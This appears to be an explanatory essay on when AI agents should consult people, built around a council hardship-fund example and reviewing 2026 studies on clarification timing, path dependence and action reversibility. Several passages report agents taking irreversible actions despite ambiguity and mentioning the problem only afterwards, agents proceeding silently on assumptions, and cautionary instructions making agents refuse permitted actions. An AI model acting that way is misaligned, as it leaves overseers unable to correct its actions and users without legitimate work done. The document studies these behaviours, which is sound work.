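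The way a tool presents a problem can affect whether an agent goes ahead with a task. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched, and varied what the search returned. When the search listed both reservations, only 6 of 36 earlier agents went ahead in more than half of their runs. When it showed only one but gave the total as two, 23 of them did. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never went ahead in either condition.

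When the search returned one reservation and gave no sign of another, these three models went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs. They had almost no way to avoid this. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent cannot look up anything that distinguishes a case with one record from a case with two, it is equally likely to act before asking in both. Telling agents to be more careful can therefore only make them more cautious in both cases. An instruction to stay within what the user had authorised reduced how often the earlier agents acted on the reported total, from 54% of runs to 9%. But it also made 16 of the 36 agents so cautious that they acted in at most a quarter of runs when only one record matched.

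Some agents mentioned the problem too late. When the search reported a second match, Qwen3.5-27B went ahead in about half of its runs. In 63% of the runs where it went ahead, its final message mentioned the other match, after an action that could not be undone. Zhao and colleagues accept telling the user instead of asking only if the user can still reverse the action. When they tested 13 earlier agents on reversible actions, 12 acted despite the second match, and 11 of those told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

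The study concerns facts about records, so it provides little direct evidence about how agents handle competing values. It does suggest that agents are more likely to ask when their tools show them the alternatives. At step 14, the agent would see that 600 forms have the same fault if its tool listed the page each form lacks, but not if the tool reported only "incomplete". Nothing in the 4,000 applications would similarly show the agent that there are two defensible ranking rules, so the council would have to point this out, for example by naming both rules in the instructions and telling the agent to ask which one to use.

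### Questions and interruptions in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often agents and people stop the work in practice, which benchmarks do not show. Its data came from late 2025 and early 2026 and included 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its questions also increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did.

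Users interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns among those with about 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work between one stop and the next. Experienced users also let Claude run with every action automatically approved more often, from about 20% of the time among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets these changes as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. It relates Claude's own questions to the complexity of the task, not to the user's experience, so the figures do not show whether Claude asks experienced users less.

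The interpretation is plausible, but higher interruption rates could also reflect harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Claude Code's default settings at the time also pushed new users towards approving each action. And interrupting is easier in short stretches of work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. An experienced user who interrupts 9% of such turns may not watch a ten-hour task as closely.

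Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches it had proposed (35% of its stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to get approval or confirmation before acting (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. Claude itself classified these reasons, and the sessions were overwhelmingly about software. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The figures show that an agent can raise many questions, but they don't measure how many value-laden choices it didn't raise.

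### Whether the agent shapes the answer

Suppose the agent does stop at step 3. It could ask, "Shall I use the standard method and help those in greatest need first?" Or it could ask, "Should we prevent as many evictions as possible, or give most of the money to people whose debts it will barely reduce?" Both questions concern the same two rules, but an officer might well answer them differently. The agent also decides which options to mention, so an officer who would have preferred a lottery may never think of one. According to this objection, the agent can still control the decision at a checkpoint, even though the officer formally approves it.

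An agent can influence the user's answer without intending to manipulate anyone, because it has to order the options, name them and leave some details out. Asking users to choose between proposed approaches is common and gives the agent plenty of room for this influence, although Anthropic's figures do not show that users would have chosen differently if the options had come from someone else. A request to approve or disapprove a single action leaves even less room for an answer the agent did not anticipate. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, four of the 12 participants wanted a third option when an action guard appeared.

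The natural response is to show reviewers the alternatives and the evidence along with the question. When the choice was between accuracy and recall, Codex with Sun and colleagues' tool let the user specify a different trade-off instead of picking one. For the hardship fund, the agent could rank the same applications under each rule, show who would gain and lose, link to the original forms and let the officer write a different rule. An officer who can see both lists has much less reason to rely on the agent's description of them.

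This reduces the agent's influence, but someone still has to choose what the officer sees. If the two rules agree on only 400 of the 1,000 grants, each selects 600 people whom the other leaves out, so the result for 1,200 applicants depends on which rule is used. The officer cannot read that many files at a checkpoint, and a sample of six could make either rule look better. The council can have a separate program, rather than the agent, draw the sample at random from the 1,200. It can also fix the wording of the question before the task starts, at least for choices it expects.

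When a choice comes up that nobody expected, the agent has to write the question and find the relevant evidence itself. The officer can ask for the original forms, or ask a colleague what the question leaves out. But an officer who is told only that "15% of applications are incomplete" has little reason to suspect that the website lost a page that 600 people had filled in.

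## How early choices limit later ones

An officer who overlooks the ranking rule at one checkpoint may notice it at the next, but by then the agent will have built more work on it. This is an example of path dependence, in which earlier choices change which later choices are available or how difficult they are. Economists use the idea to explain why some technologies persist. In a 1985 essay, Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard owed its dominance partly to accidents of the early typewriter trade. Once many typists had learned the layout, employers had good reason to buy machines that used it, and new typists had good reason to learn it. In W. Brian Arthur's 1989 model, each purchase of a technology makes it more attractive to the next buyer, so a few early and possibly random purchases can decide which of two rivals takes over the market. Path dependence doesn't require a bad outcome,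 so it could explain QWERTY's dominance even if, as other economists argue, the layout is no worse than its rivals.

Path dependence is also different from irreversibility. Anyone can still buy a keyboard with another layout, and the main obstacle is the cost of retraining. Similarly, suppose the agent distributing the hardship fund saves a copy of every file at every step. The officer could restore the files from before step 3 in seconds, but the agent would then have to do the later work again. If all of that work depends on the ranking rule, the cost of changing the rule grows like this:

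| When the officer changes the rule | Steps lost | Agent time lost | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of step 5 | 2 | 30 minutes | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
| End of step 20 | 17 | 4 hours 15 minutes | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% |
| End of step 40 | 37 | 9 hours 15 minutes | 37 ÷ 40 = 92.5% |

The last row leaves out the letters and payments, which can't be reversed by restoring files. Apart from that omission, these figures are upper limits, because some of the work would still be usable if the rule changed. An applicant's income is the same under either rule, so if the agent recorded the facts from each form separately from the scores, it could rescore all 4,000 applications quickly. If it recorded only a severity score for each form, it would have to read every form again. How much an early choice limits later ones therefore depends partly on how the agent organises its work, which the council can specify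 in advance.

The ranking rule also affects which choices the agent faces later. Suppose the page that the council's website failed to save asked about rent arrears. An agent ranking by expected benefit needs that page to tell who is about to lose a home, so it has to decide how to handle the 600 incomplete forms. An agent ranking by severity of need might need only the income and total debt on the other pages, and never raise the question of what to do about the incomplete forms.

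Before the officer can undo a choice, someone has to work out what depends on it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that agents usually carry on silently when unsure, leaving no record of their assumptions. An officer who discovers the ranking rule at step 20 may have no list of the files that used it.

### An experiment on late information

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing information helps an agent when it arrives at different points in a task. The study used 84 task variants, each with some detail left out of the request. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests how agents use software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of code repairs. The missing detail could be a goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or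 threshold) or context.

The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 added on MCP-Atlas. They had the full information from the start in one condition and never received it in another. In the other five conditions, it arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, measured against the number of actions the same model took when fully informed. It came as a casual message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format". The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment separated the value of the information from their skill at noticing they needed it. Each model tried each variant three times in each condition, for over 6,000 runs, and passed if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

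Gulati and colleagues based their predictions on a simple bound:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(t) is the value of receiving the information at time t, VOI(0) is its value at the start, and C(t) is commitment to the missing detail, measured in actions. In the hardship fund, commitment to the ranking rule is 40% at the end of step 5, so an instruction about the rule could keep at most 60% of its original value. By the end of step 20, it could keep at most 15%. Gulati and colleagues expected goal information to lose value fastest, because the goal affects almost everything an agent does, and input information to keep its value longer, because an agent can often find the right data by searching.

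The stated reason for the bound is that an agent cannot undo committed actions. This treats all path dependence as irreversible. An agent that can restore its files and has time left may recover more than the bound allows, though doing so takes extra work. Commitment is also measured as a share of the steps taken so far, so it can fall while the amount of work to redo stays the same. If the agent spent steps 21 to 40 on an unrelated job, commitment to the ranking rule would drop from 85% to 42.5%, but changing the rule would still mean redoing the same 17 steps.

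The table gives the average pass rates when the missing detail was a goal or an input.

| Benchmark and missing detail | Full information | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
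| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

On MCP-Atlas, goal information helped a great deal early in a task and not at all late. One task was to provide data in a form suitable for a spreadsheet. Without further guidance, the agents produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When they learned 10% of the way through the task that the user wanted CSV, they produced it from the start. By 50%, two of the three models described had committed to JSON and had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all of them had finished in the wrong format.

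SWE-Bench Pro gave a different result. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through passed 0.71 of the tasks, compared with 0.46 for those that never learned it. Full information raised the pass rate by 0.37, so agents that learned the goal late still got about two thirds of that gain. For the bound to hold, no more than about a third of the actions could have depended on the goal. It is also possible that the agents redid earlier work, which is usually feasible with code.

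On TheAgentCompany, the timing of missing goal information had no reliable effect. Even fully informed agents passed only 0.20 of those tasks, which left little room for timing to matter. Results for missing constraints were informative only on SWE-Bench Pro, where the pass rate fell from 0.81 when agents received the constraints 10% of the way through the task to 0.68 at 90%, still above the 0.56 for agents that never received them. Too few tasks had missing context to draw conclusions. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents without the context had a higher pass rate than fully informed ones (0.75 compared with 0.67), which suggests how noisy the smaller samples are.

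The abstract claims more than these results support. It says that goal information "loses nearly all value after 10% of execution", which is roughly true of MCP-Atlas, though a quarter of the value remained at 30%, but false of SWE-Bench Pro. It also says that delaying any kind of clarification past the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. The clearest example is input information at 90% on MCP-Atlas, which gave 0.25, against 0.33 for never asking. The difference between 0.39 and 0.40 for goals is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 18 model-task pairs, and on SWE-Bench Pro late information about goals, inputs and constraints was always better than none.

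Gulati and colleagues also conclude that the effects of timing depend mostly on the task rather than the model, because the models' results on TheAgentCompany were strongly correlated. But they compared pass rates on each variant, which would correlate anyway if the same tasks were hard for all the models.

The evidence that delay wastes work is more consistent. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when information came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. Some of these actions were useful exploration, so the amount of wasted work was probably lower.

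Late instructions can also lead agents to revise their earlier work badly. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that every figure in a budget report should be in thousands. They rescaled what they had already written, which sometimes introduced rounding errors and inconsistent formatting. An agent told at step 20 to rank by expected benefit might similarly adjust its severity scores instead of starting again, and produce a list that ranks by neither severity nor expected benefit.

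In a further 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, agents could ask a simulated user for help and were told that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the hardship fund task, an agent that asked 43% of the way through would be asking at step 17, fourteen steps after it chose the ranking rule. Newer models may ask sooner.

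Each missing detail had a correct answer, as did the gaps that Trinh and colleagues introduced in HiL-Bench, so it is only a proxy for a value-laden choice. The pass rates are therefore weak evidence of how much the officer loses by being consulted late. The figures on wasted work are more applicable to value-laden choices, because an agent that changes direction has to redo dependent work whether the old direction was mistaken or just not what the officer would have chosen.

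### Leaving the choices to the end

If a choice gets harder to change as work builds on it, perhaps the agent should avoid making it. The agent could score every application under both ranking rules, handle incomplete forms in several ways, and give the officer all the resulting lists at the end. The officer would then choose among them, and could switch lists without redoing any work because the agent would already have prepared every list. Philosophers of science have debated a similar division of labour since the 1950s, in which scientists establish the facts and leave value judgments to the people who use them.

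Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot keep to their side of this division. Their work includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, they have to decide when it is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

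An agent faces this problem at step 14. Suppose it estimates that each applicant with a missing page has an 80% chance of qualifying. If it accepts 100 of them and they all receive grants, about 20 grants, or £40,000, will go to people who do not qualify. If it rejects all 100, it will turn away about 80 people who qualify. It cannot decide whether 80% is enough without weighing those mistakes against each other.

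Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but too low for children, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" cannot suit both the vet and the doctor. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist instead report the probability, so that each of them can combine it with what is at stake in their own decision.

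The officer could use the agent's estimate in the same way. Let p be the probability that an applicant qualifies, B the good done by paying someone who does, and L the harm done by paying someone who does not. Jeffrey's rule is to choose the action with the higher expected value, so if refusing counts as zero the officer should pay when:

p × B > (1 − p) × L

If p is 0.8, the officer should pay unless L is more than four times B. Two officers could agree on p and still make opposite decisions, without the agent having to side with either.

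Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and so must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others, but admitted that the objection was one of the strongest against his view. It also applies, to some extent, to the agent. To reach 80%, the agent might assume that people who applied by phone resemble those who applied by computer. If phone users tend to be poorer, the figure is too low, and the officer who receives it will not know why.

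In practice, users may not accept a probability. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly by generalising the assumption about the form their reports must take. If the council's software has only two boxes, "eligible" and "ineligible", somebody has to turn an 80% probability into one or the other.

### Judgments buried in the data

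The case of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, raises a more serious problem for deferral. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, examined a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists assessed the same liver slides at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the request of the paper industry in 1990. Their tumour counts differed. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote.

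A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless will probably miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who counts them all as cancers will make it look more dangerous than it is and may lead to needless regulation of industry. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because most of the borderline cases occurred at the two higher doses, where the tissue showed other signs of poisoning that could have revealed the dose.

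Some researchers then interpreted the counts by assuming that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, while others assumed that a lower dose reduces the risk without eliminating it. The study could not settle the question because, with 50 female rats at each dose, it could not detect one extra cancer per hundred rats. Countries that assumed a safe threshold set permitted levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

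Douglas argues that scientists take such risks well before they accept or reject a theory, and that public decision-makers never see many of them. An agent reading 4,000 forms will also meet many borderline cases, such as whether an applicant who sleeps on a friend's sofa is homeless, or whether a loan from a parent counts as debt. If the agent settles hundreds of these questions one way, both lists it gives the officer will contain the same judgments, and comparing the lists will not reveal those judgments.

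Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, accepts that scientists who must give plain answers under uncertainty have to make value choices, but denies that they must give plain answers. In the dioxin case they could report a range of tumour counts, run the analysis with both assumptions about thresholds, vary the standard of statistical significance and publish all the results. They could also state findings conditionally, as in "if these error rates are acceptable, then...". Betz argues for this on democratic grounds, because he thinks legitimate institutions should set collective goals, not a handful of experts. The same reason applies to an agent working for an elected council.

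Critics doubt that hedging removes the judgments. Douglas has replied that researchers who report an uncertainty still have to judge whether they have estimated it accurately enough. Betz, however, questions whether the risk of error remains substantial once a claim is sufficiently cautious. "Between 300 and 900 of these applicants are homeless" is much less likely to be wrong than "612 are", but it is also much less useful for deciding whom to pay. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, objects that scientists who hedge can breach a duty not to leave a judgment to others when they ought to offer their own.

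The chapter *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that Jeffrey's approach can work where the choice of method adds little uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the uncertainty reported, but that climate science is a poor setting for it. By that test, the agent could fairly safely leave the ranking rule open, since the officer can understand two named rules. It would be harder to leave open hundreds of small judgments about what counts as debt.

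Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown, writing about climate advice, also object that early choices determine which options an adviser can present later. Suppose that at step 4 the agent saves time by recording only each applicant's income and total debt. It can then rank applicants by severity of need, but at step 33 it cannot rank them by expected benefit, because it never recorded who was facing eviction. It would have to reread the forms, and if they didn't include a question about eviction, it would have to write to 4,000 people. The agent has narrowed the officer's choice without deciding in favour of severity.

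Even when the agent keeps the necessary data, each choice multiplies the number of possible lists. Two ranking rules, three ways of treating incomplete forms and two thresholds for duplicate applications give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 lists. Ten choices with two options each would give 1,024. The officer cannot compare that many, so the agent would have to choose a few to show, and that choice could also favour one outcome.

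### What happens when many agents analyse the same data

Betz's strategy used to be laborious, because someone had to carry out every alternative analysis. AI agents can now do this with little human effort, and several studies from 2026 show how much their conclusions vary. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left every other decision to them. They completed 4,946 runs using three datasets, four models and five sets of instructions. A separate AI auditor judged 3,303 of these runs valid.

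The approved analyses still reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. On a question about television news and political opinions, they even differed on the direction of the effect. The differences came from ordinary decisions, such as which variables to control for and whether to combine several election years. Human researchers vary in a similar way. When 29 teams analysed the same football data to test whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin, 20 found significant evidence that they did.

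Agents told to look hard for supporting results found support 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that models wrote different analyses even when given the same prompt and settings again, though it tested only one task and didn't let them revise their code.

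Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) recorded how such differences develop in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four scientific questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, using everything it had learned so far to decide what to try next. It then chose one of the 100 models to report.

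In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got almost identical results. The gap then widened with each round, and again when the agents chose what to report. On immigration, it reached 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The agents' notes show one way this happened. Two agents saw essentially the same result, which linked immigration to lower support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration views took it as evidence, while the one with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries explained it and decided to adjust for them in the next round.

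Something similar could happen in the hardship fund, where an agent that reads early applications with severity in mind may record different facts from later applications than it otherwise would. But Miao and colleagues gave the agents a belief that could influence every round, so the experiment does not show that one early choice would have made the agents diverge on its own.

The final reports showed little of what had happened. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of them, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a smaller sample. An officer who sees only a well-argued final list could find it just as hard to tell that the agent might have produced a very different one.

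Miao and colleagues propose using many agents to generate a large set of acceptable analyses, then calculating an "m-value", the probability that an analysis drawn from this set would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. On the immigration question, they collected 4,392 analyses for about $100. Of the results human researchers had reported, 13.5% fell among the most extreme 5%, which suggests selective reporting.

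The council could adapt this by counting how many of the 12 lists include each applicant. The disputed choices don't affect whether someone on all 12 lists is included, so the officer could concentrate on people who appear on only some. But the count cannot settle those cases, because an applicant on nine lists has no better claim than one on three if the council thinks the rule behind those three is right. The count also depends on which lists somebody decided to produce.

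A set of alternatives can also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into a fixed list of categories, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit. It also notes that in one example, a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion. If the council varies only the choices it thought of, all 12 lists might treat a parent's loan as debt.

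Settling the main choices early may make the remaining ones matter less. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the method that one human team had documented for the football data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, and the decisions the team had not documented did not change the conclusion. That was a single case, but the council could run the same test. It could fix the ranking rule, have several agents process the same 200 applications independently, and see whether the remaining choices change who gets a grant. If they do, the officer can make those choices before the agent reads the other 3,800 forms.

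The choice of ranking rule can wait if the agent records everything that both rules need. The agent can then carry two lists forward, repeating any work that differs between them, but only until the letters go out at step 34.

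## Actions that cannot be undone

After the letters go out at step 34, the agent can still rewrite its files, but it can't take back the letters that told 4,000 people outside the council the result.

Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, distinguish decisions by how far people can repair the consequences. A manufacturer that makes too many goods this month can make fewer next month and lose little, but if it builds too large a factory, it will bear the cost for years. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that in a broader sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. This broader definition cannot help the officer decide what to review first, because it covers every action.

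Two options in the same decision can also differ in whether they can be undone. Fisher and Krutilla compare preserving the geysers in Yellowstone National Park with using their hot water to generate electricity. Congress could reverse the decision to preserve them by repealing a law, but generating electricity would eventually lower the underground pressure and stop the geysers permanently. In other cases restoration is possible but takes too long or costs too much, as when a cleared forest needs centuries to regrow.

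Restoration returns something to its earlier state. For example, if the hardship fund's agent overwrites a file of scores, the officer can bring back a saved copy. Compensation is a later action that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state, such as paying the bank charges of a household whose grant arrived late. An action is irreversible if nobody can remove its effects, or if removing them would be prohibitively difficult or expensive. If the agent sends details of one applicant's debts to another applicant, the council cannot make the recipient forget them.

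Which of these categories an action falls into depends on the circumstances. The council may easily recover a misdirected £2,000 the next morning, but a month later it may have no realistic way to recover the money from a family that has spent it on food.

### Two classifications of agent actions

Two papers apply these distinctions to the actions of AI agents. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes, and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five.

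| What people can do afterwards | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Example in the hardship fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is nothing to undo | Idempotent | R0, no effect | Reading an application |
| Restore the earlier state exactly | Reversible | R1, restorable | Editing a private file of scores after saving a copy |
| Offset the effect at an acceptable cost | Compensable | R2, compensable | Booking an interpreter who charges a fixed cancellation fee |
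| Recover only with other people's help or open-ended effort | No separate class | R3, hard to recover | Changing which staff can open applicants' files |
| Neither restore nor compensate | Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Deleting the only copy of an applicant's evidence |

Two papers classify the action that matters most at step 34 differently. Zhai and colleagues give a sent email as an example of a compensable action, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete the message.

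Zhai and colleagues wanted agents to cope with users who change their minds partway through a task. They argue that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". If a new instruction conflicts with a reversible action, the agent can easily undo the action. If it conflicts with a compensable action, somebody has to bear the burden of compensating for it, and if it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent cannot fully satisfy the instruction. A more capable model would not change this. The proof follows directly from the definitions, but the result suggests practical remedies, such as giving agents tools with an undo function and leaving irreversible steps until late in the task.

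Their measure of how reversible a task is, the reversibility ratio, seems less useful. It is the share of the available tools that fall into the first two classes. If an agent has ten tools, of which eight read or edit files, one sends letters and one makes payments, the ratio is 0.8, although the last two tools could do almost all the harm. From this ratio, Zhai and colleagues infer that reversing at least 20% of the agent's actions would cause unavoidable losses. That would follow only if the agent used all its tools about equally often, and it might send letters just once.

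They also propose a method for handling changes of mind. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, returns to the point just before it, undoes or compensates for what followed, and makes a new plan. This method may not go back far enough when the ranking rule changes. If the officer changes the rule at step 20, the agent has not yet taken any compensable or irreversible action, so it keeps all its work, including the severity scores. If the officer changes the rule after the letters are sent, the agent returns to the end of step 33, when it had already built the list. In both cases, the agent has to notice for itself that the old scores no longer apply.

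Zhai and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. In the main test, the user's change contradicted something the agent had just done. For instance, the user might ask for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner. A second instance of the agent's model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| What the agent did | Average quality | Completed actions discarded |
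|---|---|---|
| Had the new instruction from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Restarted the whole task | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Returned to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Continued under the new instruction without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignored the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 |

The method therefore saved a great deal of work, but neither it nor a full restart matched an agent that knew what the user wanted from the start. The simulation also makes compensation look easier than it is. Zhai and colleagues describe cancelled requirements as the easiest change to handle, because the agent "simply sends a follow-up cancellation notice". But real guests may already have bought train tickets, which the simulation leaves out. The notice itself would harm a family that has just read about its £2,000.

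Waghmare and Sufi set stricter conditions for calling an action restorable. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or person responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. By default, their software asks for approval of any action classed R2 or above, and it assigns unrecognised actions to R4.

Their experiments show how restoring an earlier state can cause new damage even when the result looks exact. In one test, an agent edited a text file and someone else later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change in all four versions of the test. A merge procedure removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone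 had since added, although the database then looked just as it had at the start. If council staff add notes to the applications while the agent works, restoring the files from step 3 could also erase those notes.

An action's name is not enough to determine whether it can be undone. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text, but Safari did not.

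Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools, with help from AI. Of the 203 that change anything, they put 115 in R4. Sufi later reviewed 148 of the classifications, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the new ratings, 75 matched the originals, 67 were higher and six were lower. Some of the differences arose over whether to count outsiders who might see a change. Waghmare and Sufi do not present the match rate as a measure of accuracy, and they say their work does not show that the system reduces harm in real use.

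Irreversibility is also a poor reason to forbid an action altogether. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, scored the reversibility of agents' actions from 0 to 1 and blocked those scoring below 0.8. On simulated airline tasks, four of six models did better with the block, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one of the six improved on retail tasks, and only eight of all 18 combinations of model and task type improved. These results measure task completion, so they don't show how much harm the block prevented. A council that applied such a block to the hardship fund could never send the letters telling people the result, which is part of the job.

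### Effects on people

Suppose the officer sees the list just after step 34 and decides that the agent should have ranked by expected benefit. If the two rules agree on only 400 of the 1,000 grants, the council has to write again to 600 households that have already read they would get a grant and tell them it was a mistake.

The second letter does not undo the effects of the first. A family may have turned down a loan or promised the money to a landlord, and the landlord may have called off a court hearing because of that promise. Even a family that did not act on the letter has had its hopes raised and then disappointed. If the council pays the 600 anyway, people who receive mistaken letters next year can reasonably expect the same treatment. If it refuses, applicants have less reason to believe its letters.

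Paying them anyway would be a kind of compensation, at a cost of 600 × £2,000 = £1.2 million, or 60% of the original fund. A council with large reserves might be able to afford this, which would make its letters closer to a compensable action. But most of the harm to a family that lost its flat in the meantime would remain.

The classifications miss some of this because neither requires anyone to ask the people affected whether they accept the result. For Zhai and colleagues, an action is compensable if the result is acceptable under the user's new instructions. For Waghmare and Sufi, the principal, meaning the party whose authority the agent is using, must accept the remaining difference. In the hardship fund, the principal is the council. The officer could sincerely consider an apology adequate while the 600 families do not.

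Waghmare and Sufi take disclosure seriously, but they make an exception for incidental notifications, which they classify by whether the underlying change can be reversed. For example, the agent might set an applicant's status to "refused", and the council's system might then automatically text the applicant. The agent can change the status back in a second, so the action might count as restorable even though the applicant has read the text. They acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. Until that guidance exists, the council would do better to find out which of its systems send messages automatically and classify those changes as letters.

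Some losses also differ in kind from any compensation the council could offer. Sunstein thinks people who call environmental harm irreversible may mean either that it removes future choices or that it destroys something qualitatively distinctive, such as a species. Losing a home can also mean losing something distinctive, since a later grant may pay for another flat but cannot give a child back a year at the old school. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also calls a loss irreparable when people can do something about it but not enough. The loss of future choices is easier to measure, and economists have worked out that idea in detail.

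### What it is worth to wait

Option value is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article of the same year, introduced the idea to environmental economics. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with a simple model. A planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone. Development is permanent, while land left alone can still be developed later. The planner does not yet know whether development or preservation will turn out to be more valuable, but will know by the second period. The option value is then:

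Option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D and P are the later benefits of development and preservation, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the benefit the planner can expect from learning the facts before choosing the better use, and the second is the benefit expected from choosing now, using only the averages. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns more can always ignore the new information and make the same choice as before. The argument does not depend on the planner disliking risk.

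Fisher explains that postponing the decision is valuable only because the planner will learn more, and that learning more is valuable only because the planner can still act on it. An officer who discovers the ranking rule after step 34 learns of it too late to stop the letters.

For the letters, suppose the probability that the officer would endorse the ranking is 0.7. Sending them is worth +10 if the officer would endorse the ranking and −15 if not. Waiting for review subtracts 1. If the officer refuses, no letters go out and the delay is the only loss.

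| | Officer would endorse (0.7) | Officer would refuse (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send at once | +10 | −15 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 |
| Wait for review | +10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 = 6 |

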